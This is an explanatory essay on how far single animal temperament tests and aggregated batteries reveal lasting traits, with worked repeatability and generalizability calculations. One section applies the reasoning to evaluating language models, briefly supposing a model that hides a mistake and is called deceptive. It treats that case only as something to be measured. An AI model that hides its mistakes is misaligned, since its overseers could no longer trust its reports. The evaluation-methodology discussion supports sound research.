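# Single tests and aggregated test batteries in judging animal temperament, and what they imply for language models

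## What a temperament test is and what its score is taken to show

In a temperament test, a person puts an animal in a standard situation for a few minutes, scores what it does, and infers what sort of animal it is. In the open-field test, for example, an experimenter moves a rat from its home cage to a walled arena it has never seen, then spends a few minutes counting the floor squares it enters and the droppings it leaves. If the rat enters few squares and leaves many droppings, the experimenter records it as fearful.

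There is little dispute about the counts, but calling the rat "fearful" makes a claim about how it behaves on other days and in other places. The word describes the rat's temperament. Temperament, which many researchers call "animal personality", is a lasting tendency to behave in one way rather than another, compared with others of its kind. Breeders use such descriptions to decide which animals to mate, and shelters use them to decide which dogs may go home with a family. *Results of Behavioral Evaluations Predict Length of Stay for Shelter Dogs* (McGuire, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports that about half of the shelters in one survey did not offer food-guarding dogs for adoption.

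### The standard tests

The psychologist Calvin Hall introduced the open field in the early 1930s and used defecation in it as an index of timidity. *The Open-Field Test* (Walsh and Cummins, 1976) reviews the four decades of work that followed. Under its definition, which still applies, the experimenter places the animal in a novel open space surrounded by a wall that prevents escape. Most other features varied between studies. Arenas were round, square or rectangular, and included a half-metre square for mice and a whole room for human infants. Researchers used some thirty different measures. Bright light almost always made animals move less, yet fewer than a third of the articles mentioned the lighting.

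Several other rodent tests set an animal's inclination to explore against its avoidance of bright, exposed places. The elevated plus-maze is a cross-shaped platform with walls along two opposite arms and none along the other two. In *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice Is More Consistent*, Tucker and McCabe (2017) tested mice on a maze half a metre off the floor. The score is the share of a five-minute trial that the animal spends on the open arms, and a low share counts as anxiety. In the light-dark box, a door joins a bright chamber to a dark one, and the experimenter times how long the animal stays in the light.

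The emergence test starts with the animal inside a shelter, and the score is how long it takes to come out. *RTL1/PEG11 imprinted in human and mouse brain mediates anxiety-like and social behaviors* describes a version for mice in which the shelter is a small opaque box in the middle of an open field, and the experimenter removes the lid after half a minute. In a novel object test, the experimenter introduces an unfamiliar object and records the animal's response, typically how soon it approaches.

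A shelter dog evaluation is longer. At the New York shelter that McGuire and colleagues studied, staff ran nine tests in a fixed order about three days after a dog arrived. An evaluator stared at the dog in its kennel and then spoke to it kindly, ignored it and stroked it, lifted its lip to look at its teeth, handled its feet, tail and ears, and played with it and abruptly stopped. The evaluator used an artificial hand to try to pull away the dog's food bowl and then a chew. A stranger knocked and came in. Last, the dog met another dog on a leash. These tests form a battery, which is a set of different tests whose scores people read together. Each dog went through it once, and the shelter put dogs with worrying results on behaviour plans without retesting them.

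### What "fearful" can mean

When the experimenter writes that a rat is "fearful", the word can mean three things, each needing quite different evidence. It can summarize the record, for example that the rat entered twelve squares and left six droppings in five minutes, which is hard to get wrong except by miscounting. It can predict that the rat will again move less than its cage-mates if it is returned to the arena next week. Or it can mean that the rat tends to shrink from things in general, such as a new cage, a strange smell or an unfamiliar hand, and only this third claim is about temperament.

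A temperament score can predict how an animal will behave in the same test again even when the claim about its temperament is wrong. *On the validity of a single boldness assay in personality research* reports a case in damselfish. The researchers gave the fish an emergence test in an unfamiliar environment and also observed them repeatedly in their home tanks, recording how active they were and how soon they left shelter after a disturbance. Behaviour in the home tanks was highly repeatable, so earlier observations predicted later ones. But it did not correlate with the emergence scores, whether the researchers used the first, second or third home-tank observation or an average that allowed for the fish getting used to the procedure. One emergence trial is a noisy measurement, so noise may have hidden a weak relationship.

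Many behavioural ecologists would object that this sets the bar too high. In *Animal personality*, Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012) define personality as differences between individuals that persist through time, and a trait as a specific behaviour that differs between individuals and stays consistent within them. By that usage, a repeatable score in one test is already a personality trait. The definition suits someone who studies how natural selection acts on one behaviour, but not most people who use the tests. A family adopting a dog wants to know how it will react when they or their children reach into its bowl, not how it reacts to an artificial hand.

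Psychologists use "trait" in a more abstract sense, to mean a tendency that nobody observes directly and that shows in many behaviours. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a review of tests of emotional state in animals, likewise cites a definition of a trait as a stable individual tendency that appears across various situations. Claims about temperament are about traits in this sense.

Even an experimenter who wants to measure a trait in this broad sense has to decide which trait the score reflects. *Towards a comparative approach to the structure of animal personality variation* (White, Pascall and Wilson, 2019) points out that researchers have used the open field to infer boldness, activity, anxiety and exploration. Most studies of personality still rest on a single behavioural measure. The procedure also affects which trait the test measures. Carter and colleagues distinguish between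 forcing an animal into the arena, which is more likely to bring out fear, and letting it walk in from a refuge, which is more likely to bring out curiosity.

### Trait, state and repeatability

A rat that sits motionless in the arena may be timid, or it may be an ordinary rat that has just heard a door slam. A trait is a lasting tendency, such as timidity, while a state is a temporary condition, such as fright. Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety*, argue that the usual practice of giving one test on one occasion mainly measures passing states, which they say depend on both the animal's traits and its surroundings. *Balancing consistency and flexibility*, a study of optimism in rats, describes the plus-maze, the open field and the dark-light box as measures of state anxiety. For some purposes, a measure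 of state is what the experimenter wants. A pharmacologist testing a drug that calms mice for an hour, for example, can compare treated with untreated groups without knowing any individual mouse's traits.

To separate trait from state, experimenters have to test the same animals more than once. A trial is one animal going through one test once, and an occasion is the day or session when trials take place. In an invented example, an experimenter puts four rats in an open field on three days and records how many seconds each spends in the central part, away from the walls.

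| Rat | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average | Variance around its own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 31 |
| B | 15 | 22 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| C | 27 | 18 | 24 | 23 | 21 |
| D | 18 | 31 | 29 | 26 | 49 |

An experimenter who stopped after the first day would have rated D more fearful than A, but over the three days D spent nearly twice as long in the open as A.

Repeatability, written R, puts a figure on how far the rats differ from one another and how far each differs from itself. It is the share of all the variation that lies between individuals:

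R = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between individuals and W the variance within them. W is the average of the last column, (31 + 19 + 21 + 49) / 4 = 30. For B, start with the four averages. They lie 6 and 3 seconds below the overall mean of 20 and 3 and 6 seconds above it, so their variance is (36 + 9 + 9 + 36) / 3 = 30. Some of that is luck, since averages of three scores would differ a little even among four identical rats, by W / 3 = 10. Taking this off leaves B = 20, and R = 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4.

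So two fifths of the variation in single scores is between rats, and the rest is within each rat. R is also the expected correlation between scores from the same animals on two different days. The invented figure is plausible, since *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* cites two meta-analyses with averages of about 0.4 and 0.48. Bell et al. (2009) mention in their meta-analysis of repeatability that the same calculation can measure agreement between observers who score the same animals.

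Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, stresses that R describes a particular set of data. If the experimenter had owned only rats A and B, the same calculation would have given a negative R, which in practice means no detectable repeatability, even though neither rat would have behaved differently. R also doesn't show why animals differ. Wilson imagines animals that seldom leave their own patch of an uneven habitat. Differences between the patches make the animals differ consistently, which raises R. Likewise, if rats A and B had lived next to a noisy pump throughout the three days, the pump would have accounted for part of their apparent timidity.

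Reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between individuals, which would show up again in a fresh measurement. For a single trial like those in the table, without a pump, that share is R. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, for instance by predicting behaviour elsewhere. Carter and colleagues repeat an old analogy in which the researcher is an archer aiming at the trait. Reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, and validity is how close they land to the centre of the target. The number of seconds a rat spends in the middle of an arena could be perfectly repeatable and still mostly measure how active the rat is, rather than how fearful.

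In a 1967 experiment described by Walsh and Cummins, Whimbey and Denenberg tested rats in the open field on four days and again later, alongside many other tests. On the first day, rats that moved more also tended to defecate more, but on later days the more active rats defecated less. Moving more on the first day therefore seems to go with higher emotionality, at least in those rats (Walsh and Cummins warn that nobody had shown the same for other strains and species). By that standard, the few squares crossed by the rat from the beginning would be a sign of calm, while its many droppings would be a sign of fear. Walsh and Cummins call giving only one trial "of doubtful value" for this reason. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem if movement is simply added up over the four days, because the total combines a sign of fear with a sign of its absence.

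### Why people test once

Some researchers test each animal only once and treat the scores as showing lasting differences between individuals, an assumption that *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* calls the "individual gambit". According to *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, the great majority of studies that repeat their measurements take only two per animal. Researchers take so few measurements mostly for practical reasons, some of them good.

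The most obvious reason to test an animal only once is that repeated testing takes time and work. Walsh and Cummins attribute the open field's popularity largely to its simplicity and speed, and repeating the test loses both advantages. To get repeated open-field scores from seven species of small fish, White and colleagues ran 5,109 trials on 1,479 fish, which at about five minutes a trial comes to more than 400 hours of filming. They also had to anaesthetize and tag every fish to tell them apart, and leave at least two days between a fish's trials. A shelter has even less opportunity to repeat a test. The dogs in the New York study stayed an average of 19.7 days from arrival to adoption, and staff needed the results near the start of that stay.

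Extra trials also raise a welfare concern, because some tests work by frightening the animal. Varga and colleagues measured a rapid rise in the stress hormone corticosterone after rats went through one such test. As Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019) explain in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, reducing suffering is a central aim of efforts to refine animal experiments. Every extra trial therefore needs a justification. Welfare can also be a reason to test each animal more, since Varga and colleagues expect better measurement of each animal to let experimenters use fewer animals.

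The most interesting reason is that many of these tests depend on the animal never having seen the apparatus before. When Tucker and McCabe put mice in the plus-maze on five successive days, the share of time they spent on the open arms fell from about 22% to about 7%, mostly right after the first trial. Waiting a week between trials made little difference. Researchers call this one-trial tolerance. Another sign of it is that anti-anxiety drugs that send a rodent out onto the open arms on its first visit no longer do so on its second.

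A fall in the group's average does not by itself rule out retesting. If every mouse spent fifteen percentage points less time in the open, their order would stay the same, and comparing individuals depends on that order. But the failure of the drugs suggests that the second trial measures something else, perhaps what the mouse remembers. How serious this problem is depends on the apparatus. In the elevated zero maze, a ring-shaped relative of the plus-maze, Tucker and McCabe saw time in the open drop only from about 40% to 33% over five daily trials. The need for novelty is a strong reason not to repeat the plus-maze a day later, but a much weaker reason not to give the same mouse a different test.

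### The question, for animals and for language models

If one trial reveals little about an animal's temperament, an obvious remedy is aggregation, which means averaging or summing scores from several trials, occasions, tests or observers. The choice among these matters a great deal. Twenty trials in the same arena would show very precisely how a rat behaves in that arena, but could leave its behaviour everywhere else as uncertain as before. If the arena happens to measure activity instead of the intended trait, repeating the trial would not correct the error.

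People who measure language models face the same problem. A researcher writes a scenario in which a model could, say, admit a mistake or hide it, samples one response (a run), scores it, and reports that the model is honest or deceptive. That word can again be a record of one response, a prediction about the same scenario, or a claim about what the model tends to do across situations, including ones nobody has written down. Some of the reasons for testing an animal only once don't apply to models. Another run usually costs little, and if each run starts afresh, the model doesn't remember earlier ones, so the scenario stays new to it. A researcher can therefore easily collect a thousand runs of a single scenario, but these show how the model responds to that scenario and aren't strong evidence of a trait. To call the model honest, the researcher also has to know how many other scenarios are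 needed and how much they must differ from one another.

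## How much one trial says about an animal

The four invented rats had a repeatability of 0.4, which is close to the average for real animals. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) collected 759 published estimates of the repeatability of various behaviours and found an average of 0.37. This means that, on average, a little more than a third of the variation in single scores comes from differences between animals that last from one measurement to the next, and the rest comes from changes within each animal and errors in scoring.

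### Where the figure of 0.37 comes from

Bell and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers in July 2008 for studies in which researchers had scored the same behaviour in the same individuals more than once. They accepted only estimates that express R as a share of variance, as in the example of the rats, and left out domesticated and zoo animals. That gave them 114 studies of 98 species, from crickets to elephant seals. Excluding two very large studies, the average sample was 39 animals. When Bell and colleagues gave more weight to more precise estimates, the average R stayed at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.38.

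That interval is narrow because there are so many estimates, even though they vary widely. *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, a recent review by Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, still uses 0.37 as the average but puts typical values anywhere from near zero to roughly 0.8. Few of the estimates behind the 0.37 average come from temperament tests, and more than three fifths concern courtship or mate choice. Only two of the studies fall under exploratory behaviour, both on birds, and only three of all the studies are on mammals. For a rat in an open field, 0.37 is therefore only a reasonable first guess.

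Repeatability varied widely with the kind of behaviour. Mating behaviour, choice of habitat and aggression were the most repeatable, while activity, mate preference and migration were the least. The low figure for activity is a problem for the open field test, which is usually scored by counting the squares an animal enters. For mate preference, Bell and colleagues suggest that the first test may itself lower repeatability, because a female who has seen one set of males knows more about the available mates when she chooses again. A first visit to the plus-maze may similarly change how an animal behaves on its second.

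Bell and colleagues found that behaviour was more repeatable in the field than in the laboratory in every subset of the data they tried. They had expected the opposite, since conditions vary more outdoors. One explanation they offer is that varied surroundings give each animal its own small niche, which makes the animals differ more in their behaviour. If that is right, some of the extra repeatability may last only as long as each animal stays where it is, like the apparent timidity of the rats that lived beside the noisy pump.

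Bell and colleagues found that behaviour was more repeatable when measurements were less than a year apart than when they were further apart, but only after they removed two huge studies, one of fruit flies and one of kestrels, that had dominated the comparison. A year is a crude dividing line, since it is longer than a cricket's whole life. Short intervals can also mislead, because observations close together in time tend to resemble each other, as Mitchell, Dujon and colleagues point out in *Temporal autocorrelation*. A rat with a mild infection on Monday probably still has it on Tuesday. If an experimenter tests it on both days, its sluggishness will look like a trait, and R will be too high for predicting behaviour next month.

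Taking more measurements per animal did not raise R. This is as it should be, because R describes a single score however many scores went into estimating it. (What extra trials do for an animal's average is a separate matter.)

### What 0.37 means for one animal

Suppose a test of fearfulness has an R of 0.37 and its scores follow a bell curve. An animal that scores one standard deviation above the mean looks more fearful than about 84% of the others. How fearful is it likely to be in the long run?

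R, the expected correlation between two trials, is 0.37. So if an animal scores one standard deviation above the mean for fearfulness in one trial, the best guess for both its next score and its lasting average is only 0.37 standard deviations above the mean. The uncertainty around its lasting average has a standard deviation of √(0.37 × 0.63), or about 0.48. That leaves more than a one in five chance that the animal is calmer than average overall.

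Comparing two animals is about as risky. The correlation between a single score and the lasting average is √R, here 0.61. For bell-shaped scores, the chance that one trial each puts two randomly chosen animals in the right order is 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π (arcsine in radians). This is 71%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chance that a second trial each would give the same order as the first is lower, at 62%, because both trials are noisy.

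These calculations treat all animals as equally changeable, which they probably aren't. Bell and colleagues stress that R describes the group, and that some individuals are likely to be more consistent than others. An experimenter can't tell from one trial how consistent a particular animal is.

### Five tests on the same piglets

An average over 98 species can't show whether some temperament tests are more repeatable than others. To find that out, researchers have to give several tests to the same animals. Ferreira, De Angelis and colleagues (2025) did this with 80 male piglets in *Bridging human and animal personality*. Each piglet took five tests at about six weeks of age and repeated them two weeks later. Four of the tests were established or recently developed, and the fifth, BIBAGO, was new. Its name combines the behavioural inhibition and behavioural activation systems, two supposed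 systems of motivation, with the surname of Charlotte Goursot, who devised it. In this test, the piglet gets a familiar ball full of treats at the same moment as an experimenter waves a plastic bag.

Every test yields several measures, such as time spent moving, number of calls and delay before touching an object. Ferreira and colleagues therefore computed a form of R that uses the whole profile of measures. They compared the distances between each piglet's own two profiles with the distances between profiles of different piglets. Much as with an ordinary R, a value near 1 means that a piglet's two profiles are very similar, and a value near 0 means that they are no more similar than profiles from different piglets.

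| Test | What the piglet meets | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | An empty, unfamiliar arena | −0.01 |
| Human approach | A stranger in a blue paper overall | 0.15 |
| Novel object | A spiked rubber toy or a construction cone | 0.25 |
| Novel peer | An unfamiliar pig behind a mesh fence | 0.27 |
| BIBAGO | A treat ball and a waving plastic bag | 0.36 |

The margins of error are about 0.05 to 0.09, so the order of the best three tests is uncertain, but the gap between the open field and the BIBAGO is much too large to be chance. The BIBAGO's inventors also ran this comparison, which is a reason for some caution. However, they repeated their test on a separate group of females, 19 of which took it twice, and got 0.43.

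Many researchers rely on the open field test, yet its most familiar measure, how much the animal moves about, was not repeatable on its own. Calls and jumps were not repeatable either, but the time a piglet spent rooting at the floor and walls was. Earlier studies of pigs had disagreed about whether locomotion and rooting in the open field are repeatable, so the figure of −0.01 does not settle the question even for pigs.

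A less damaging explanation for part of the result is that the piglets may have become used to the arena. As a group, they behaved differently in the second round, and this change accounted for about 24% of the variation in open-field behaviour, compared with less than 10% in every other test. The open field always came first, so a piglet had never been in a test arena before its first open-field trial. By its second, it had been in one four times, and changing the wall panels may not have made the place seem new again.

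A change of this kind can sharply lower R even if the animals' order stays the same. Suppose rats like those in the earlier example, with a variance of 20 between individuals and 30 within them, are each tested twice, giving an R of 0.4. If every rat's time in the centre then falls by ten seconds on the second day, the correlation between the two days is still 0.4, because subtracting the same number from every score can't alter a correlation. But each rat's two scores now differ more on average, so the variance within individuals rises from 30 to 80, and the ordinary calculation gives an R of about −0.07. An experimenter can avoid this by subtracting each day's average from that day's scores before calculating R. *Using repeatability to study physiological and behavioural traits* criticises most studies for ignoring change over time, and Ferreira and colleagues describe no such correction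 for their profile figures. The piglets' order in the open field may therefore have been steadier than −0.01 suggests, though the figures don't show that it was steady.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

People usually want to know whether a temperament score is related to something else, such as aggression, survival or behaviour in a home. Noise makes these relationships look weaker than they are, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

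Think of each score as the animal's lasting average plus a deviation that belongs to the moment. Suppose that an animal's deviation in one test has nothing to do with its deviation in the other. The deviations then add nothing to the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. They do widen the spread of each set. Lasting averages account for only a share R of the variance, so the standard deviation of the scores is 1/√R times that of the lasting averages. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Dividing the same covariance by these larger numbers gives

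observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of the two behaviours. This shrinkage goes by the name of attenuation. Adolph and Hardin (2006), in *Estimating Phenotypic Correlations*, trace the equation to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904.

If fearfulness and aggression truly correlate at 0.5, and each has a repeatability of 0.37, scores from a single trial of each will correlate at about 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.19. With the same repeatability, even two behaviours that express the same trait would correlate at only 0.37 in single trials.

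A correlation of 0.19 is also much harder to detect than one of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 29 animals with perfect measurements, but about 227 with single noisy trials. With single trials on 39 animals, the typical sample in the data of Bell and colleagues, the chance of detecting it is only about one in five. Many researchers who report that two tests are unrelated may have tested too few animals, too few times.

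*Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* reports correlations of this size from a natural population followed for eight years. Willingness to take risks correlated at 0.16 with response to novelty and at 0.32 with aggression. If both behaviours in each pair had a repeatability of 0.37, the true correlations would be about 0.42 and 0.86. These corrected figures depend heavily on the assumed repeatability, R. For a behaviour like the piglets' open-field profile, with an R of about zero, the correction would involve dividing by a number close to zero. Adolph and Hardin recommend using the corrected figure to estimate how strong a relationship is, but not to test whether one exists, because it produces too many false positives.

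Attenuation can't explain every weak correlation. The damselfish's single emergence scores didn't match their behaviour at home. If R was 0.37 for emergence and close to 1 for the home tank, a true correlation of 0.5 would still have shown up as about 0.3, so noise probably wouldn't have hidden a strong relationship.

### The individual gambit

Noise can make true relationships look smaller, but if each animal is tested only once, even the direction of a correlation may be wrong. *On the usage of single measurements in behavioural ecology research* (Niemelä and Dingemanse, 2018) argues against relying on the individual gambit, the assumption that differences seen once stand for lasting differences. Behavioural ecologists increasingly correlate behaviour with an animal's other characteristics to explain why individuals differ. That question is about lasting differences, and a single measurement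 can't separate them from temporary ones.

The trouble comes when the deviations in the two tests are related after all. An experimenter might test a rat for fearfulness and then for aggression on the same afternoon, when it is hungry, or unwell, or has just heard a door slam. Whatever affects it in one test probably affects it in the other. The formula then needs a second term:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂) + correlation of the deviations × √((1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂))

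When both repeatabilities are 0.37, the observed correlation is 0.37 times the true correlation plus 0.63 times the correlation of the deviations, so passing influences count for more than lasting ones. Suppose that fearfulness and aggression have no lasting relationship, but that their deviations correlate at 0.3. The observed correlation is then 0.63 × 0.3, or about 0.19, the same as in the earlier case, where the true correlation was 0.5 and the deviations were unrelated. Researchers with only one trial per animal on each test could not tell these two cases apart.

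The observed correlation can even have the wrong sign. If the lasting correlation is −0.3 and the deviations correlate at +0.3, the observed correlation is about +0.08. This could easily happen when animals face a trade-off, such as when bolder individuals are lastingly worse at some other task, but every animal is both bolder and better at that task on days when it has eaten well. Testing more animals only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading figure.

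Defenders of the gambit reply that separating the two correlations takes more animals, and more trials on each, than most researchers can manage, and that a poor estimate of the right quantity may be no better than a good estimate of a related one. They have a point about the effort required, but whether the gambit is safe depends on the correlation between deviations, which researchers can't learn from single trials. Researchers who have to rely on the gambit can reduce the risk by giving the two tests on different days, so that one bad day doesn't affect both.

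### Why a low figure need not condemn a test

It would be tempting to rank tests by R and throw out those at the bottom. Wilson's account of R gives good reasons not to. R is a ratio, and it can be low because the animals are alike, as rats A and B were in the earlier example, or because each of them varies a great deal. The variation within an animal can in turn be scoring error or a real response to changing circumstances. Here are three invented groups of rats in the same arena:

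| Group | Variance between rats | Variance within rats | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rats | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Rats of very similar temperament | 5 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Rats that respond strongly to conditions | 20 | 120 | 0.14 |

The test measures the similar rats as precisely as the ordinary ones, and a single score is typically off by about five and a half seconds (the square root of 30) in both groups. R is lower for the similar rats only because they differ less from one another. A test for food guarding could likewise have an R near zero in a shelter where no dog guards its food, and still be a good test. Someone who wants to know whether a dog exceeds a fixed limit should look at the size of the error as well as R. The rats in the third group differ from one another as much as the ordinary ones do, but any single score is a poor guide to a rat's average, even if the scoring is flawless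 and the rat's scores change because it reacts sensibly to noise, light or hunger.

Researchers often draw conclusions from R that it doesn't support. *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* surveyed 430 researchers about two groups of animals, one with a higher R than the other. Only a third chose the answer that R alone doesn't show whether the groups differ in flexibility or in how much their members differ from one another. Reporting the two variances separately would answer the question, but only 27 of the 88 papers in the accompanying review did so.

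Two teams can also get different values of R from the same data. If three observers score the rats and differences between observers add a variance of 10, including that variance in the total gives 20/60 = 0.33, while removing it gives 20/50 = 0.40. Both are legitimate answers to different questions. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that many researchers make this choice without noticing, because standard software leaves some sources of variation out of the total by default.

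A high R can also be misleading. Wilson simulated animals with lasting differences in body mass and a second trait that depended only on mass, apart from measurement error. Dividing the trait by mass, as physiologists often do, produced a typical R of 0.40. Including mass in the statistical model instead gave an R of 0.01. A researcher who divided the distance each animal travels by its size could similarly mistake a lasting difference in size for one in activity.

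### Comparing groups instead of individuals

One trial per animal is often enough for questions about groups. Suppose an experimenter tests 20 rats from each of two strains once in the open field to see whether the strains differ on average. With the variances of the ordinary rats, each strain's average has an error variance of (20 + 30)/20 = 2.5. Testing ten rats per strain twice would take the same number of trials but raise the error variance to (20 + 15)/10 = 3.5. A second trial on the same rat helps average out only the variation within rats, while a trial on a new rat also helps average out the variation between them. For a fixed number of trials, testing new animals is therefore always better for this purpose, though not if the aim is to use as few animals as possible.

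A low R doesn't invalidate a well-designed comparison of strains, breeds or drug treatments. Two strains can differ reliably on average even when one trial is a poor guide to how fearful any individual rat is. But the comparison works only if the chance deviations differ from rat to rat. If the experimenter tests one strain on Monday, while builders are drilling next door, and the other on Tuesday, the drilling affects all 20 rats of the first strain, and adding more rats on the same two days won't remove its effect.

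## What averaging removes and what it leaves

An experimenter studying one rat rather than its strain can test that rat repeatedly and average the scores. Each additional trial cancels some of the noise, but how much depends on whether errors are correlated across trials. Some errors remain no matter how many trials are averaged.

### How reliability grows with the number of trials

Averaging several scores leaves a rat's lasting average alone, because it is the same in all of them, while the deviations of the moment partly cancel. If the deviations have variance W and are unrelated to one another, the sum of two of them has variance 2W. Halving that sum to get an average divides its variance by four, which leaves W/2. By the same reasoning an average of k trials leaves W/k. With B again for the variance between animals, the reliability of the average is

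R_k = B / (B + W/k)

Dividing top and bottom by B + W, and remembering that R = B / (B + W), turns this into

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910, Brown in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*. Lee and Harris (2025) write in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that Spearman and Brown were the first to see the need to estimate reliability when people take a test only once. To do so, the tester splits the test into halves, correlates the two half-scores, and uses the formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the whole test.

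For the four invented rats, with B = 20 and W = 30, averaging over three days raises the reliability from 0.40 to 20 / (20 + 30/3) = 0.67. A rat's three-day average is typically off by about 3.2 seconds (the square root of 30/3), compared with 5.5 seconds for a single score.

The formula gives these figures for a behaviour with a typical repeatability of 0.37. The last column uses the earlier calculation, which assumes two randomly chosen animals and scores that follow a bell curve.

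| Trials averaged | Reliability | Chance of putting two animals in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 91% |

The first few extra trials raise reliability the most. At an R of 0.37, going from one trial to three adds 0.27 to the reliability, while going from seven to twenty adds only 0.12. Psychologists conventionally ask for a reliability of at least 0.80. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (JoonHo Lee, 2026) computed reliability for 889 public datasets and found that 30% fell below that threshold, even on a lenient definition. It also notes that the textbook usually cited for such thresholds recommended 0.90 for applied decisions, which presumably include whether to place a dog with a family. Reaching 0.90 takes 16 trials at an R of 0.37, and if R is only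 0.15, even reaching 0.80 takes 23.

### When the formula promises too much

The derivation holds only if the added trials are interchangeable with the first, so that each reflects the same lasting differences equally well, and their deviations are unrelated to one another.

According to Lee and Harris, when the same people take a test twice, the two results are interchangeable only if the people haven't changed and aren't affected by memory of the first test, fatigue or practice. All of these problems can arise with animals. The plus-maze is the worst case, because a mouse's second visit may measure something different from its first. Suppose the first trial has an R of 0.50, and scores on the second vary just as much but are unrelated to lasting differences. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.67 for the average of the two, but the actual reliability is 0.25, so the first trial alone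 would be more reliable than the average.

Related deviations do their damage less visibly. If the deviations of any two trials correlate at c, the variance left in an average of k trials is no longer W/k but

W × (c + (1 − c)/k)

and however large k becomes, this never falls below cW. Say the experimenter tests the ordinary rats ten times within a fortnight, and slow-changing influences such as a mild infection make the deviations correlate at 0.2. The error variance is then 8.4, where unrelated deviations would have left 3, and the reliability is 0.70 instead of 0.87.

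The experimenter would probably not notice, because a two-week infection looks like a trait, as the two-day one did. The experimenter would estimate an R of 0.52 from these ten trials, put it into the formula, and report a reliability of 0.92, which holds only within the same fortnight. Nakagawa and colleagues use "pseudo-repeatability" for estimates that are wrong because the data cover a narrower range of conditions than the conclusion does. One of their examples is an animal observed only at midday but described as if it had been observed all day.

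### Splitting the error into parts

Spearman and Brown's formula has a single error term, W, for everything that makes an animal's score differ from its lasting average. Lee Cronbach and colleagues replaced it with several terms in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and called the result generalizability theory. They use the word facet for any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the test, the day or the observer. Before calculating anything, the experimenter has to decide which facets the conclusion should generalize across. Lee and Harris stress that the right choice depends on what the scores are for.

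Suppose an experimenter gives several rats several tests of fearfulness on several days and puts all the scores on a common scale. The variation that affects how the rats compare with one another has four parts. The share of variation given here for each part is invented.

| Part | What it consists of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Some rats are more fearful than others, averaged over all tests and days | 0.20 |
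| Animal-by-test | A rat is bolder in the arena than in the maze, compared with other rats, whatever the day | 0.20 |
| Animal-by-day | A rat is unusually timid on Tuesday, whatever the test | 0.15 |
| Residual | Everything else, including a rat's odd reaction to one test on one day | 0.45 |

Only the first part is temperament in the broad sense. The table leaves out anything that shifts every rat's score equally, such as a brighter lamp on Wednesday, because equal shifts don't change the rats' order.

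The experimenter can recover these shares from three correlations. Scores from the same test on two different days share the animal part and the animal-by-test part, so they correlate at 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Two different tests on the same day share the animal part and the animal-by-day part, which gives 0.35. Different tests on different days share only the animal part, which gives 0.20. Subtracting the last correlation from each of the others gives the two middle rows, and the rest is the residual. This requires testing the same animals on at least two tests and two days. With a few dozen animals, the subtractions are rough because each correlation has its own margin of error.

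Averaging shrinks each kind of error according to how many times the experimenter has sampled its source. For t tests, d days and n trials in all, spread evenly, the generalizability coefficient is

G = animal / (animal + animal-by-test/t + animal-by-day/d + residual/n)

It is an ordinary reliability coefficient, except that its error term includes variance from the facets the experimenter has chosen to generalize over. When every test takes place on every day, n is t × d. When each trial is a new test on a new day, t, d and n are equal.

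### Three ways to spend ten trials

One trial has a coefficient of 0.20. If the experimenter can afford ten trials per rat, they can all go into one test on ten days, or into ten tests on one day, or into ten different tests that each have a day to themselves. With the invented shares:

| Design | 1 trial | 3 trials | 10 trials | 100 trials | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, repeated on new days | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
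| New tests, all on one day | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A new test on each new day | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In the first row, repetition shrinks the animal-by-day part and the residual but not the animal-by-test part, because t stays at 1. With unlimited days the coefficient approaches 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.50, which four different tests on four different days already reach. In the second row, the rats' condition on that one day affects every score, so the ceiling is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.57. Only in the third design can the coefficient approach 1. Its errors are all unrelated, so its figures equal those given by the Spearman-Brown formula for an R of 0.20.

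Mixed designs fall in between, with a coefficient of 0.56 for five tests each given on two days and 0.53 for two tests each given on five days. Mixed designs may be more realistic, because ten distinct tests of fearfulness are hard to find, and ten tests in a single day would exhaust a rat and let each test affect the next.

The order of the first two rows depends entirely on the shares. If the animal-by-test share were smaller than the animal-by-day share, repeating one test on new days would beat giving many tests at once. For people doing practical tasks, the share that depends on the task is usually large. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) call this the most important empirical result for performance assessment in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, and conclude that a dependable score needs many tasks.

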